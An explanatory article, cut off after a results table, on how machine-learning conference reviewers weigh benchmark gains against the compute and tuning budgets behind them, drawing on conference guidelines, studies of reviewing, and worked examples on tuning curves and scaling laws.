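# Peer review of compute-intensive machine-learning papers: benchmark gains, efficiency and the resources behind a result

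## How is a machine-learning paper reviewed, and where does compute come in?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behavior from data. A researcher builds a model, a large formula with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers step by step until the model does its task well. Most of the field's research appears at annual conferences, where a paper counts about as much as a journal article does in biology. Authors submit a finished manuscript by a fixed deadline, other researchers review it as unpaid volunteers, and the conference accepts or rejects it some months later.

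Three conferences cover the whole field of machine learning: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). CVPR (the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition) is the main venue for work on images and video. The natural-language-processing conferences share one reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review (ARR), named after the Association for Computational Linguistics.

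Most machine-learning papers report experiments, which require compute, the processing power used to train, tune and test models. One paper may need a laptop for an afternoon, while another may need thousands of specialized processors for weeks. Both go to the same pool of reviewers, and sometimes both claim the best score on the same test.

### Submissions and reviewers

ICLR, CVPR, ICML and NeurIPS each accept roughly one in four submissions. ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, or 27.4 percent. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers and the chairs rejected 779 for breaking the rules. Among the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, the acceptance rate was 39 percent. CVPR accepted 4,089 of 16,092 submissions for 2026, and submissions were up 24 percent in a year (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). The fact sheet of ICML (2026) lists 24,661 submissions and 6,552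 acceptances. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

The growth in submissions is recent. Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference data, lists 6,743 NeurIPS submissions for 2019 on its *nips statistics* page. For ICLR, it lists 7,304 submissions in 2024 and 19,814 in 2026, the latter slightly above the official total.

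The number of reviewers has not grown as fast as the number of submissions. Between January and May 2026, submissions to a single ACL Rolling Review (ARR) cycle rose from 10,518 to 17,087, while the number of reviewers rose from 8,633 to 10,636, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). The number of qualified area chairs, the senior reviewers who weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, rose only from 1,415 to 1,424, so the load per area chair went from about seven papers to twelve. ARR responded by requiring more reviewing from the people who submit. ICLR has gone further and set submission quotas for 2027 because, according to its policy, growth had begun to "strain the review system". No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and the ICLR chairs stressed that they do not consider 20 a reasonable number either.

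Part of the pressure on reviewers comes from how much each researcher now writes. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimated that output per faculty member in AI had doubled in a decade to more than 4.5 papers a year. They count a professor who works in several areas as a fraction of a person in each, so the figure is a better guide to the trend than to how many papers any one professor publishes. This workload affects how compute is reviewed, because a volunteer with four papers to judge can compare two numbers in a results table in seconds, but finding out how much compute produced them, or whether the comparison was fair, takes much longer, and often the paper does not contain the answer.

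### From deadline to decision

A paper submitted to CVPR by the November 13, 2025 deadline goes through a committee with four ranks. Six program chairs run the conference and make the final decisions. Below them are about 900 senior area chairs and area chairs, and the senior area chairs check recommendations for consistency. Reviewers read the papers closely.

The paper goes first to an area chair, who suggests reviewers with the help of matching software. An algorithm then assigns reviewers based on those suggestions, each reviewer's load and any conflicts of interest. Reviewers had from December 15 to January 12 to write their reports, and each paper was to get at least three. Reviewers who missed the deadline risked the rejection of all their own papers.

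Review is double-blind, meaning that authors do not learn who judged their paper, and neither reviewers nor area chairs see the authors' names. This anonymity is imperfect, because authors may post their manuscript publicly before review and reviewers are trusted not to look for it. In the 2026 round, a malicious user scraped the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs from OpenReview, the platform on which ICLR runs its reviewing, and released them for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed, and the ICLR chairs reset every score to its value before the authors had replied and gave each paper a new area chair. Anonymity also does little to hide an institution's wealth, since a reviewer who reads that a model was trained on several thousand processors can guess what sort of institution paid for it.

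Each review includes written comments and scores. The ICML form has four ratings from 1 to 4, for soundness, presentation, significance and originality, followed by an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a rating of the reviewer's own confidence. Soundness means whether the evidence supports the claims, and ICML instructs reviewers to judge it separately from impact. NeurIPS (2026) uses a similar six-point scale. At both conferences, the description of a 4, the lowest score that favors acceptance, gives "limited evaluation" as its example of a weakness. Evaluation is the part of a paper that depends most directly on compute, so a small compute budget can lower a paper's scores even though neither form has a field for the budget.

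The authors then see the reviews and may answer them in a rebuttal. CVPR released reviews on January 22, and replies were due by January 29. NeurIPS allows a reply of up to 10,000 characters to each review but no revised manuscript, whereas ICLR lets authors revise the paper during the discussion. At NeurIPS, the area chair also writes a first assessment before the authors reply, identifying the points that could change the outcome.

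After the rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores. The area chair then weighs the reports and recommends a decision in a meta-review. The decision isn't calculated from the scores, and NeurIPS tells its area chairs, "Don't focus too much on the scores," and advises them to read the comments instead. They may overrule unanimous reviewers if they write a justification as thorough as a full review. At CVPR, each area chair discusses borderline papers with two colleagues, the senior area chairs check the resulting decisions, and the program chairs finalize them. Authors received their decisions on February 20, a little over three months after submitting.

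### What reviewers find in an empirical paper

An empirical paper usually proposes a method, such as a new way of training a model, and tries to show that it works better than existing methods, called baselines. The methods are compared on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks and datasets that anyone can use to score and rank methods, such as a set of labeled photographs with accuracy as the score. A results table typically has one row per method and one column per benchmark, with the best number in each column in bold. When a new method beats every published score on a benchmark, its authors claim the state of the art, or SOTA.

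Suppose a new method with three new components scores 84.1 and the best baseline scores 83.4. These two scores do not show which components produced the 0.7-point gain, so authors add ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time and measure the score again. If the score stays at 84.1 without the second component, that component contributed nothing to the gain.

Two sample reviews that ICLR offers to newcomers show what good reviewers do with such material. The first, which leans toward acceptance, concerns Dual-AC, an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The paper compares it with two established algorithms, PPO and TRPO. The reviewer wanted an ablation on more tasks, with performance curves "with and without the improvements." The algorithm looks several steps ahead, and looking further takes more computation, so the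 reviewer asked how performance changes with the number of steps. The reviewer also asked how training time compares with that of the baselines.

The second sample review recommends rejection. The reviewer suspected that a well-known baseline, DQN, had lost on two small control tasks only because the authors never adjusted its settings for them. DQN had done better than the new method on the Atari game Pong, where its standard settings already fit. The reviewer also objected to an experiment in which every method ran with the same step size, a setting that controls how far each update moves the model's numbers. The comparison may have been unfair despite the equal settings, because that value may have suited the new method. Searching for a method's best settings is called tuning, and the tuning budget is the number of configurations tried, or the compute used, in that search.

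### Units of compute

Papers report compute in several units that measure different things. The most common is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor (the type of chip on which most models train) running for one hour. Eight GPUs running for 72 hours use 8 × 72 = 576 GPU-hours. The table describes the same run in the other units, assuming that each GPU averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and draws 700 watts.

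| Unit | What it measures | The example run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hour | Processor time | 576 | The speed of the GPU; a new model may do several times the work of an old one |
| Floating-point operation (FLOP) | Arithmetic steps on decimal numbers | about 8.3 × 10²⁰ | Time that chips spend waiting for data |
| Energy, in kilowatt-hours | Electricity | about 400 | Cooling and the rest of the machine, unless authors add them |
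| Parameter count | Adjustable numbers in the model | 1 billion, for instance | How long the model trained |

The second figure is 576 hours times 3,600 seconds per hour times the operations per second. FLOP, an amount of work, is easy to confuse with FLOPS, operations per second, which is a speed. Unlike the other items in the list, the parameter count measures the size of a model, and by itself it is a poor guide to the compute used. As a rule of thumb, training the language models now in common use takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By that rule, the example run could train a model with one billion parameters on about 138 billion tokens. Training a model of the same size on ten times as much text would take ten times the compute.

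### Three points at which compute enters

If a new method used 576 GPU-hours and the baseline 100, the extra compute may account for some or all of the gain. Comparing the methods at the same compute budget, or across a range of budgets, separates the effect of the method from that of the extra compute. The Dual-AC reviewer who asked about running time was requesting part of that information.

The search for good settings is much harder to see. Suppose the 576-hour run followed a search of 30 configurations, each run at a tenth of the full length. That search used 30 × 57.6 = 1,728 GPU-hours, three times as much as the run in the table, and a paper can leave it out without saying anything false. The baseline may have had no search at all. The Dual-AC reviewer found a similar omission. The appendix mentioned several settings of one parameter but gave no results for them. Compute disclosure,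 a statement of the hardware, time and total compute behind a paper, solves this problem only if it covers the search and the failed runs as well as the final one.

Finally, compute matters when reviewers ask for more experiments. Suppose a reviewer wants four ablations of the 576-hour model, each with a full training run. Together they need 2,304 GPU-hours. That takes twelve days on the original eight GPUs, longer than CVPR's one-week reply window, but three days on 32 GPUs. A seemingly reasonable request can therefore be impossible for a group with fewer GPUs. CVPR limits requests to small experiments that authors could run "with academic resources," and NeurIPS reminds reviewers that authors may lack the computing infrastructure for large experiments at short notice.

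### Two questions

This dispute took shape around 2019, when the models that set records in language processing were becoming too expensive for most university groups. That year, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated the energy used to train and tune such models, and the essay *Green AI* argued for judging research on efficiency as well as accuracy.

Reviewing a compute-intensive paper raises two questions, and arguments about one often turn into arguments about the other. The first is how much weight a benchmark gain deserves, which depends on whether the higher score shows that the method is better and how much that matters if it does. The second is whether the resources behind the gain should count in judging the paper, for instance because few others could repeat the work, because electricity has a cost, or because authors with small budgets cannot compete on scores.

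The two questions can have different answers. A company might use 100,000 GPU-hours on a careful compute-matched comparison, and its gain would be solid evidence even to a reviewer who thought the compute excessive. A student might claim a gain after 20 GPU-hours against an untuned baseline, and using so little compute would not make the claim any stronger. But the first question, whether the gain is real, already requires some knowledge of compute budgets. Even a reviewer who thinks the amount of compute is the authors' own business has to ask how much each method in the table was given, because otherwise the reviewer can't tell whether the 0.7 points came from the method or the hardware.

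## What are reviewers told about benchmark results, and do they follow it?

ICLR, CVPR and ARR tell reviewers that a paper can deserve acceptance without beating the best published score. NeurIPS states this only for theory papers, and ICML's review form does not mention the state of the art. The table gives the current wording.

| Venue | On the best published score | On efficiency |
|---|---|---|
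| ICLR | Value to the community "does not necessarily require state-of-the-art results" | Not in the criteria |
| CVPR | "Beats SOTA ⇒ accept" and "Fails SOTA ⇒ reject" are both errors | A model comment credits a method that cuts running time by 40 percent |
| ACL Rolling Review | "SOTA results are neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution" | One of several ways in which a paper can improve on earlier work |
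| NeurIPS | Theory papers need not outperform the best applied models | Work that shows "improved efficiency, fairness, etc." is "equally valuable" |
| ICML | Not on the review form | Not on the review form |

ICLR asks reviewers to judge significance by whether a submission adds knowledge, which it does when its authors "convincingly demonstrate new, relevant, impactful knowledge." In a list of frequent questions, ICLR adds that a lack of state-of-the-art results "does not by itself constitute grounds ..." Reviewers can still count weak results alongside other faults, as the writer of ICLR's sample rejection does. That reviewer opens with four reasons: the algorithm lacks justification, the authors never show that their problem exists, the experiments are hard to follow, and the writing is imprecise. The reviewer later notes that an established baseline did better on Pong, as one piece of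 evidence about the experiments.

ARR's rule on benchmark results appears in a list of sixteen heuristics, shortcuts that let a reviewer dismiss a paper without examining it. H5 is the objection that the results do not surpass the latest SOTA. ARR says this is not a fault if the paper never claimed a record, which implies that a paper that does claim one must have it. H7 is the objection that a method is too simple. ARR replies that complexity is no merit in itself, and that simpler solutions tend to be less brittle and easier to deploy. It also concedes that such comments sometimes point to a real problem, so it asks reviewers who have made one to look at the paper again.

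ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has the most procedures for enforcing such rules. Under its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024), area chairs watch for reviews that complain that "results are not sota" and ask the reviewers to fix the reviews. Since October 2024, authors have also been able to report faulty reviews, and area chairs consider these reports in the meta-review.

CVPR's 2026 training material for reviewers pairs bad comments with better ones. It lists "Beats SOTA ⇒ accept" as an example of intellectual laziness. In the suggested replacement, the reviewer acknowledges that the method has the best score on a benchmark, notes that the gains come mainly from more training data, and asks for controlled experiments on the model architecture. Like compute in the 576-hour example, training data can raise a score whatever the merits of the method. CVPR classifies the demand that a paper beat the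 state of the art on every benchmark as "policy entrepreneurism," its name for requirements that reviewers invent.

NeurIPS and ICML both tell reviewers that originality does not require an entirely new method, and that work offering new insight by evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable." NeurIPS extends this to work that demonstrates better efficiency or fairness, where ICML's wording is "improved understanding." If a paper matches the best score with a tenth of the compute, an ICML reviewer therefore has to credit the saving under significance, where the criteria include whether modest improvements could still be of practical use.

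The NeurIPS sentence covers only originality, and its comparison is with a new method. A reviewer can accept that a more efficient version of an old method is original enough to publish and still rate its significance low, because the NeurIPS questions on significance include whether a paper addresses a difficult task "in a better way than previous work." NeurIPS does not define "better" there, so a reviewer can read it as a higher score or as greater efficiency.

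### What the rules leave open

No conference tells reviewers to demand state-of-the-art results, but the top ratings still depend on experiments. At ICML, a 5 (accept) calls for "good-to-excellent evaluation" and a 6 for "strong evaluation," while "weak evaluation" is one of the examples for a 2. The form does not define a strong evaluation. A reviewer can ignore the state of the art, as ICLR and ARR advise, and still mark a paper down for testing on two benchmarks instead of ten or only on small models. Adding benchmarks or larger models takes more compute. The descriptions of a 5 and a 6 also mention "resources," which probably means released code and data, though the form does not define the word.

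ICML gives its area chairs a more modest standard. Under its instructions, a paper should be accepted if it is sound, well written, not redundant, and "useful to at least some fraction of the ICML community." None of these criteria depends on a ranking. But area chairs work mostly from the reviews, and the reviewers have already rated the paper on the other scale.

CVPR's sample justifications for reviewers also favor papers that beat existing methods. In the strong-accept example, the reviewer praises a method that "substantially outperforms existing methods across multiple benchmarks" and is satisfied by the timing comparisons the authors supplied when asked how much computation it requires. The weak-accept example concerns a paper that does not beat every existing method but teaches something about the trade-off between efficiency and accuracy. Two invented examples are weak evidence of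 policy, and both recommend acceptance. Still, a new reviewer who learns from them will notice that the paper with the better benchmark results got the higher rating.

The instructions also give reviewers little help in weighing a gain against the compute it took. In the running example, the new method scores 84.1 after 576 GPU-hours and the baseline 83.4 after 100. An ICLR reviewer knows that the paper did not need the extra 0.7 points, and a NeurIPS reviewer knows that a method reaching 83.4 in 20 GPU-hours would also have been valuable. Neither has any guidance on whether 0.7 points justify almost six times the compute, so two conscientious reviewers could follow the instructions and reach opposite conclusions. A fixed exchange rate between points and compute would be a poor remedy, since 0.7 points may matter a great deal in one application and not at all in another.

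ARR comes closest to a rule about budgets. Its list of common problems in papers includes baselines "not sufficiently well-tuned for a fair comparison" and presenting the best result from an unknown number of trials. Both concern the tuning budget, so they bear on whether the gain is real. ARR also reminds reviewers that a more efficient algorithm can be a significant contribution even if it doesn't sound exciting, and lets them reflect this in the overall score.

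### Complaints in real reviews

In *LAZYREVIEW*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how often reviewers use the heuristics that ARR warns against. They took 684 reviews of 476 papers from ARR's 2022 rounds, before reviewers had widespread access to chatbots. They used GPT-4 to search the weaknesses section of each review for passages that might match one of these heuristics. It returned 1,776 passages, most of them a single sentence.

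Three people then judged a sample of 100 passages and found that about a quarter did not belong. If that share holds for the rest, the reviews contained about 1,300 genuine cases, or nearly two per review. The paper also reports that the model missed none, but the sample contained only passages the model had already picked, so the number of complaints it overlooked is unknown.

Two doctoral students with reviewing experience saw the whole review but not the paper, and labeled each passage with a heuristic, "none," or "not enough information." A postdoctoral researcher settled disagreements. Purkayastha and colleagues measured the students' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.31 with ARR's 2022 text as the only guide, 0.38 with fuller definitions, and 0.52 with an example for each heuristic.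 A new group of annotators, labeling the same passages with the same three guides, got 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48.

These numbers are low for people who know the field. They agreed readily when a passage was harmless, but had trouble deciding which rule a harmful one broke. Some of the gap between rules and practice may therefore come from the rules themselves, which are hard to follow if even experienced readers apply them differently.

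The most frequent label among the 500 passages that the students labeled was "extra experiment," a demand for more experiments without proper justification (H13 on ARR's list). "Not novel" and "language errors" came next, and "not SOTA" and "too simple" were rarer. Purkayastha and colleagues published the frequencies as a bar chart without exact numbers, but its scale stops at 80, so even the most common label applied to at most about one passage in six.

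Exact counts exist for only a small part of the data, the 50 passages that both students labeled in the last round of work on the guidelines. The students agreed on five demands for extra experiments. One labeled a single passage "too simple", the other labeled none, and neither used the label "not SOTA". Fifty passages are too few to estimate how common a rare complaint is, but the counts fit the ranking in the larger set.

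A language model trained on the students' labels classified the other 1,276 passages. "Extra experiment" was again the most common label, but "not SOTA" made up a larger share than it had among the students' labels. Purkayastha and colleagues attribute this to the pace of machine learning, which quickly makes records obsolete. That cannot explain the difference, because both parts of the dataset come from the same 2022 reviews. The model may have applied the label more readily than the students did. One annotator checked 100 of the model's labels and agreed with them only moderately (kappa 0.56), so many of them may be wrong.

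Whether a demand for another experiment is lazy depends on whether the paper's evidence already supports its claims. The annotators did not have the paper, so some of the "extra experiment" passages were probably fair requests. "Not SOTA" may be undercounted, since a reviewer who is disappointed by a score can ask for another benchmark or a newer baseline instead of complaining about the ranking. One review that the dataset uses to illustrate "extra experiment" first asks why a method's performance drops on one dataset, then asks for results on more datasets.

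The example for "too simple" is more direct. Its reviewer complained that the method "really just boils down to playing with the temperature settings," which most people adjust in passing, and doubted that this was enough for a long paper. The same reviewer had "no problem with what is currently in the paper." H7 targets this kind of judgment, but the reviewer also argued that adjusting a known setting is not a new method. ARR's rule does not settle how much novelty a long paper needs.

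The organizers of ACL 2023 found that heuristics of this kind accounted for 24.3 percent of the problems that authors reported in the reviews they received. Authors with low scores have an incentive to report faults, so the figure reflects their grievances as much as the quality of the reviewing.

### What goes with a high score

Researchers have also studied which features of a paper go with a high or low rating. They usually use ICLR because it publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. In *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021) collected 16,853 reviews of papers submitted between 2017 and 2020. They used keywords to sort 95,208 sentences into five subjects: novelty, motivation, experimental results, related work and presentation. They then trained a language model for each subject to tell praise from criticism, with accuracies between 85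 and 95 percent, and compared the praise and criticism in each review with its score.

About two thirds of the sentences concerned experimental results. That share is partly an effect of the method, because the keywords for that subject included everyday words such as "results" and "data." Most reviewers who gave a paper more than 6 out of 10 did not criticize its novelty, motivation or presentation, but they tolerated some flaws in its experiments and coverage of related work. Wang and colleagues suggest that reviewers who already like a paper propose further experiments to improve it.

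Criticism of the experiments is not rare in favorable reviews, which suggests that reviewers don't simply reward the best numbers. This is only weak evidence, because the category "experimental results" covers very different remarks, such as "the method loses to the baseline" and "an ablation is missing." A reviewer might forgive a missing ablation but never a losing score, and this analysis would count both criticisms the same way.

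Newer reviews show a similar pattern. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, collected more than 74,000 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and used language models to sort the strengths and weaknesses reviewers mentioned. Reviewers criticized low-rated papers for their writing, experiments and methods, and praised high-rated ones for novelty and sound methodology.

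Both studies fit the reading that poor experiments can get a paper rejected, but adequate ones are not enough for a top rating, which takes an idea that reviewers find new. That would be reasonably close to what the conferences ask for. Benchmark scores would still play a large role among lower-rated papers, where most rejections occur. The studies cannot confirm this reading, since a paper with weak experiments often has other weaknesses, and reviewers who dislike an idea may look harder for flaws in its experiments. Neither study compares papers' ratings with their positions in the benchmark rankings, which would show directly whether reviewers reward record scores.

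### What highly cited papers value

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, and several coauthors annotated more than 3,500 sentences from 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers of 2008–09 and 2018–19 to identify the values they expressed. Birhane describes the method in a doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). Two people independently annotated 40 percent of the papers, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.61. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that in the version of the study released in 2021, performance was the most common value and appeared in 87 percent of the papers.

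Efficiency was also among the common values, so authors care about more than high scores. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) later built on the same idea. Three researchers read 100 abstracts and settled on ten recurring values, with performance, novelty, efficiency and simplicity listed separately.

The 87 percent figure is strong evidence of how influential authors present their work, but much weaker evidence about reviewing. Birhane's group studied published, highly cited papers, with no rejected papers for comparison. If 87 percent of rejected papers also stressed performance, stressing it would have made no difference to acceptance. Citations come from readers after publication, who have their own reasons to prefer the method with the best score, especially if they want to use it. The papers are also older than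 ARR's 2021 heuristics, so they are no evidence of whether reviewers follow them.

The study is only indirect evidence about reviewers, who are mostly authors themselves. People who present their own work by its performance are likely to look for performance in the work of others. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* describes the result as a feedback loop, in which emphasis on performance leads later research to emphasize it even more. The paper connects this loop to compute, since higher performance often requires training a larger model.

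### The case for looking at scores

Benchmark scores help reviewers because anyone can look up the best published result and compare it with a new one, at least when both papers use the same test in the same way. Scores are also quick to check, which matters to volunteers with little time. CVPR advises its reviewers to plan four to six hours for each paper, including one or two hours for reading it. No reviewer can repeat a 576 GPU-hour experiment in that time, and ARR does not require reviewers to run any code.

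Many reviewers also work outside their specialty. At ICLR 2020, 47 percent of reviewers had not published in the area of the papers they judged, according to complaints at the time cited by Wang and colleagues. These reviewers may not know whether an idea is new, but they can see that a method beats five known baselines. The other criteria are more open to dispute. "Not novel" was also among the most common unsupported complaints in the ARR reviews, and a rule that discouraged attention to scores might lead reviewers to judge papers on vaguer grounds.

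*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) examined ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2020 and found a strong institutional bias in decisions, even after controlling for paper quality. Benchmark results might protect lesser-known authors from this bias, because a score is the same whoever reports it. But the protection is incomplete, since a well-funded group can often get a higher score by using more compute.

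The position paper *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that scores are a problematic measure of a publication's worth, "and a noisy one at that." In the running example, the difference between 84.1 and 83.4 on a test of 1,000 questions is seven questions. The standard error of a single score near 84 percent is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000), or about 1.2 points, which is larger than the 0.7-point lead. A larger test would reduce the error, and testing both methods on the same questions also helps. Results tables seldom show whether the lead holds under either check.

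A benchmark score is good evidence that one method does better than another on a given test under given conditions. It is poor evidence that a paper is worth publishing, because a method can win for reasons that teach readers nothing, and a careful study can teach them a great deal without winning. ARR's condition on H5 is consistent with this difference. Reviewers should hold a paper to a record score only if it claims one, and should otherwise judge it on what it does claim.

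### Reasons that a review does not show

Reviewers seem to break the rules on SOTA openly only rarely, at least in ARR's reviews from 2022. They demand unneeded experiments much more often. But the reviews would look the same whether reviewers have accepted that a paper need not beat the best score or still want it to and have learned not to write that down.

ARR and CVPR both give reviewers reason to be careful about how they criticize weak benchmark results. ARR's area chairs look for the discouraged phrase, and CVPR suggests a more polite wording, which says that the method "underperforms" on one benchmark and that the authors could explain why. The polite wording is more useful to the authors, but reviewers who use it don't have to change their rating.

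Purkayastha and colleagues saw something similar when they gave two pairs of doctoral students 50 reviews with lazy passages to rewrite. One pair had ARR's guidelines, and the other had the guidelines plus labels marking the faulty passages. Two senior readers judged that the rewrites made with labels followed the guidelines better than the originals in 90 percent of comparisons, and better than the rewrites made with guidelines alone in 75 percent. The students who had only the guidelines often just moved a criticism from the weaknesses section to the general comments, which made the review gentler but kept the objection. A rule may therefore change the text of a review without changing the reviewer's judgment. The experiment cannot show whether the students' opinions changed, because they did not have to give the papers new scores.

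ARR expects some mismatch of this kind. If a reviewer gives a low soundness score without naming a major fault, ARR tells them that "your review is not a faithful explanation of your recommendation," and suggests unconscious bias or a forbidden heuristic as a possible cause. But this rule can't identify a reviewer who was put off by a losing benchmark score and then justified a low rating with other, genuine flaws, since most papers have a few.

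Other influences on reviewers also do not appear in the review text. No reviewer writes that a paper deserves acceptance because of where it came from, so the institutional bias that Tran and colleagues found is not visible there. Neither is the influence of fellow reviewers. Kargaran and colleagues found that the other reviewers' scores were among the strongest predictors of whether a reviewer would change a rating, and that many changes, mostly upward, came within an hour of the reviews' release, before most authors could have replied. The study had no control group of reviewers who never saw the other scores, so the researchers do not claim that reviewers' influence on one another explains all of the convergence in scores.

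Reviews also don't cover papers that were never submitted. Authors who believe that reviewers want state-of-the-art results may hold back a careful study that falls short, or use another month of compute to beat the baseline. If they do, reviewers will rarely complain about missing state-of-the-art results, because authors have already adapted to the demand.

An experiment could measure how much a benchmark score influences reviewers, even if they don't acknowledge it. Organizers would give two groups of reviewers the same manuscript with one number changed, so that the method narrowly wins in one version and narrowly loses in the other. Any difference in ratings beyond chance would then come from the ranking. The organizers would need many manuscripts, because reviewers' ratings of the same paper already vary a great deal, and they would have to tell the reviewers afterward that one version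 was false.

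## What does a benchmark gain show when one method had more compute?

In the running example, a new method scores 84.1 after 576 GPU-hours and the best baseline scores 83.4 after 100. Someone who only wants the more accurate model can choose the new method and ignore the difference in compute, but a reviewer has to judge the claim that the method itself is better.

Extra compute can raise a score in three ways, even if the new idea contributes nothing. Researchers can try more settings and keep the best one, train a larger model or train it for longer, or let the finished model do more computation before it answers.

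### The best of many trials

To tune a method, authors compare its settings, called hyperparameters, on validation data (examples held back for this purpose) and report the test score of the best one. The more settings they try, the higher the best one tends to score.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived a formula for this effect. Suppose the authors drew their settings at random and ran N trials. The formula estimates the best validation score they should expect from a search of only n trials:

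E[Mₙ] ≈ Σᵥ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Here Mₙ is the best score among n trials, and E[Mₙ] is its average over many repeated searches. V is the score of a single random trial, and v runs over the observed scores. P(V ≤ v) is the share of the N trials that scored v or lower, and P(V < v) is the share that scored strictly lower. The best of n independent trials is at most v only if all n are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n fall below v leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v. The formula weights each score by that probability and sums the results.

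If four trials scored 80, 81, 82 and 83 and n = 2, the best score is 83 with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. The probabilities for 82, 81 and 80 are 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the expected best score is about 82.1. For n = 1, the formula gives the average, 81.5.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of random trials for each follow a normal distribution with mean 80 and standard deviation 0.5. One group runs 8 trials of the first method and can expect a best score of about 80.71. Another runs 64 trials of the second and can expect about 81.17. The second method leads by 0.46 points on average, and it scores higher in eight comparisons out of nine, because each of the 72 trials is equally likely to be the best and 64 of them belong to the second method. If the spread comes from real differences in quality between settings, the lead will hold up on new data, but it still isn't evidence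 that the second method is better. If the spread is only chance error in the validation scores, the lead will vanish on new data.

Extra trials add less as their number grows. Going from 64 to 512 trials adds about 0.35 points, so an imbalance matters most when one side did hardly any tuning. With the same half-point spread, trying 30 configurations, as in the running example, adds about one point over a single trial, and the baseline may have had only one. That is more than the 0.7-point lead, provided that the short search runs picked the configuration that is best at full length.

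The formula's estimate is slightly low because it allows a search to draw the same trial twice. Averaging over the six pairs of different trials in the small example gives 82.3 instead of 82.1. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this error never raises the estimate and derived a corrected formula. In one of their simulations, based on results for two document classifiers, the estimate from 25 trials put the wrong classifier ahead. They also found that the usual 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70 percent of the time for a search of 20 trials. Authors can now use the confidence bands from *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023), whose actual coverage exactly matches the stated level.

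Plotting the expected best score against the number of trials n gives a tuning curve, and the curves of two methods can cross. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each for two text classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple older method, had the higher expected accuracy for searches of fewer than 10 trials, and a neural network was better for longer searches. They also compared three ways to feed words into a sentiment classifier. The simplest was best for budgets under two hours, a more elaborate one was best between about six hours and a day, and a version of that one with further training was best for larger budgets, such as ten days. They estimated that random search would need 18 GPU-days to match the published score of BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model whose paper did not report a tuning budget.

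Dodge and colleagues also argue that if the method with the smaller budget wins, the result stands, because more tuning would only have widened its lead. If the method with the larger budget wins, as with the 0.7-point lead, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. Reviewers often could not tell which case applied, at least in 2018. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from that year's EMNLP, a natural-language-processing conference, only 10 percent gave the number of trials.

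### Larger models and longer training

Error usually falls as training compute grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a method's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 and is 10.0 percent after 1,000 GPU-hours. Quadrupling the compute multiplies the error by 4 to the power −0.05, or 0.933, so the error should be about 9.3 percent at 4,000 GPU-hours. If a rival paper reports 9.5 percent at 4,000 GPU-hours, its result is better than the published 10.0 percent, but the first method would have done slightly better with the same compute.

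Another way to compare the methods is to measure how much compute each needs to reach the same error. On this curve, the old method reaches 9.5 percent after about 2,800 GPU-hours, while the rival needs 4,000. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the ratio between such amounts, called the compute multiplier, to compare ways of choosing training text. A method with a multiplier of 2 needs half the compute for the same performance, and the rival's multiplier would be about 0.7. The paper's comparison uses more than 500 trained models, 53 for each dataset, across a thousandfold range of compute.

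Measuring the curve matters, because a guess about its shape can reverse the verdict. The usual formula for language models, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, present it, is

loss = ε + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text, p is the number of parameters and d the amount of training data. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to their runs, and ε is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. Compute grows with p × d. When p and d are in the best proportion, the part of the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −ab/(a + b), which is −0.05 if a and b are both 0.1. The example above had no floor. If 5 of the 10 points of error were a floor, quadrupling the compute would take the old method only to 5 + 5 × 0.933, or about 9.7 percent, and the rival's 9.5 would be an advance after all.

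If the baseline in the running example followed the curve without a floor, its score would rise from 83.4 at 100 GPU-hours to about 84.8 at 576, above the new method's 84.1. That estimate is a reason to ask for the experiment but can't replace it, since nobody has measured the baseline's curve.

### What equal tuning did to earlier claims

Several groups have rerun published comparisons after tuning every method thoroughly. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) did this for models that predict the next word. The baseline was the LSTM, a 1997 design, and the newer models were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which an automated search had found. An automatic tuner ran about 1,500 trials per model. The table gives test perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

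| Model | Published, 24 to 28 million parameters | After tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
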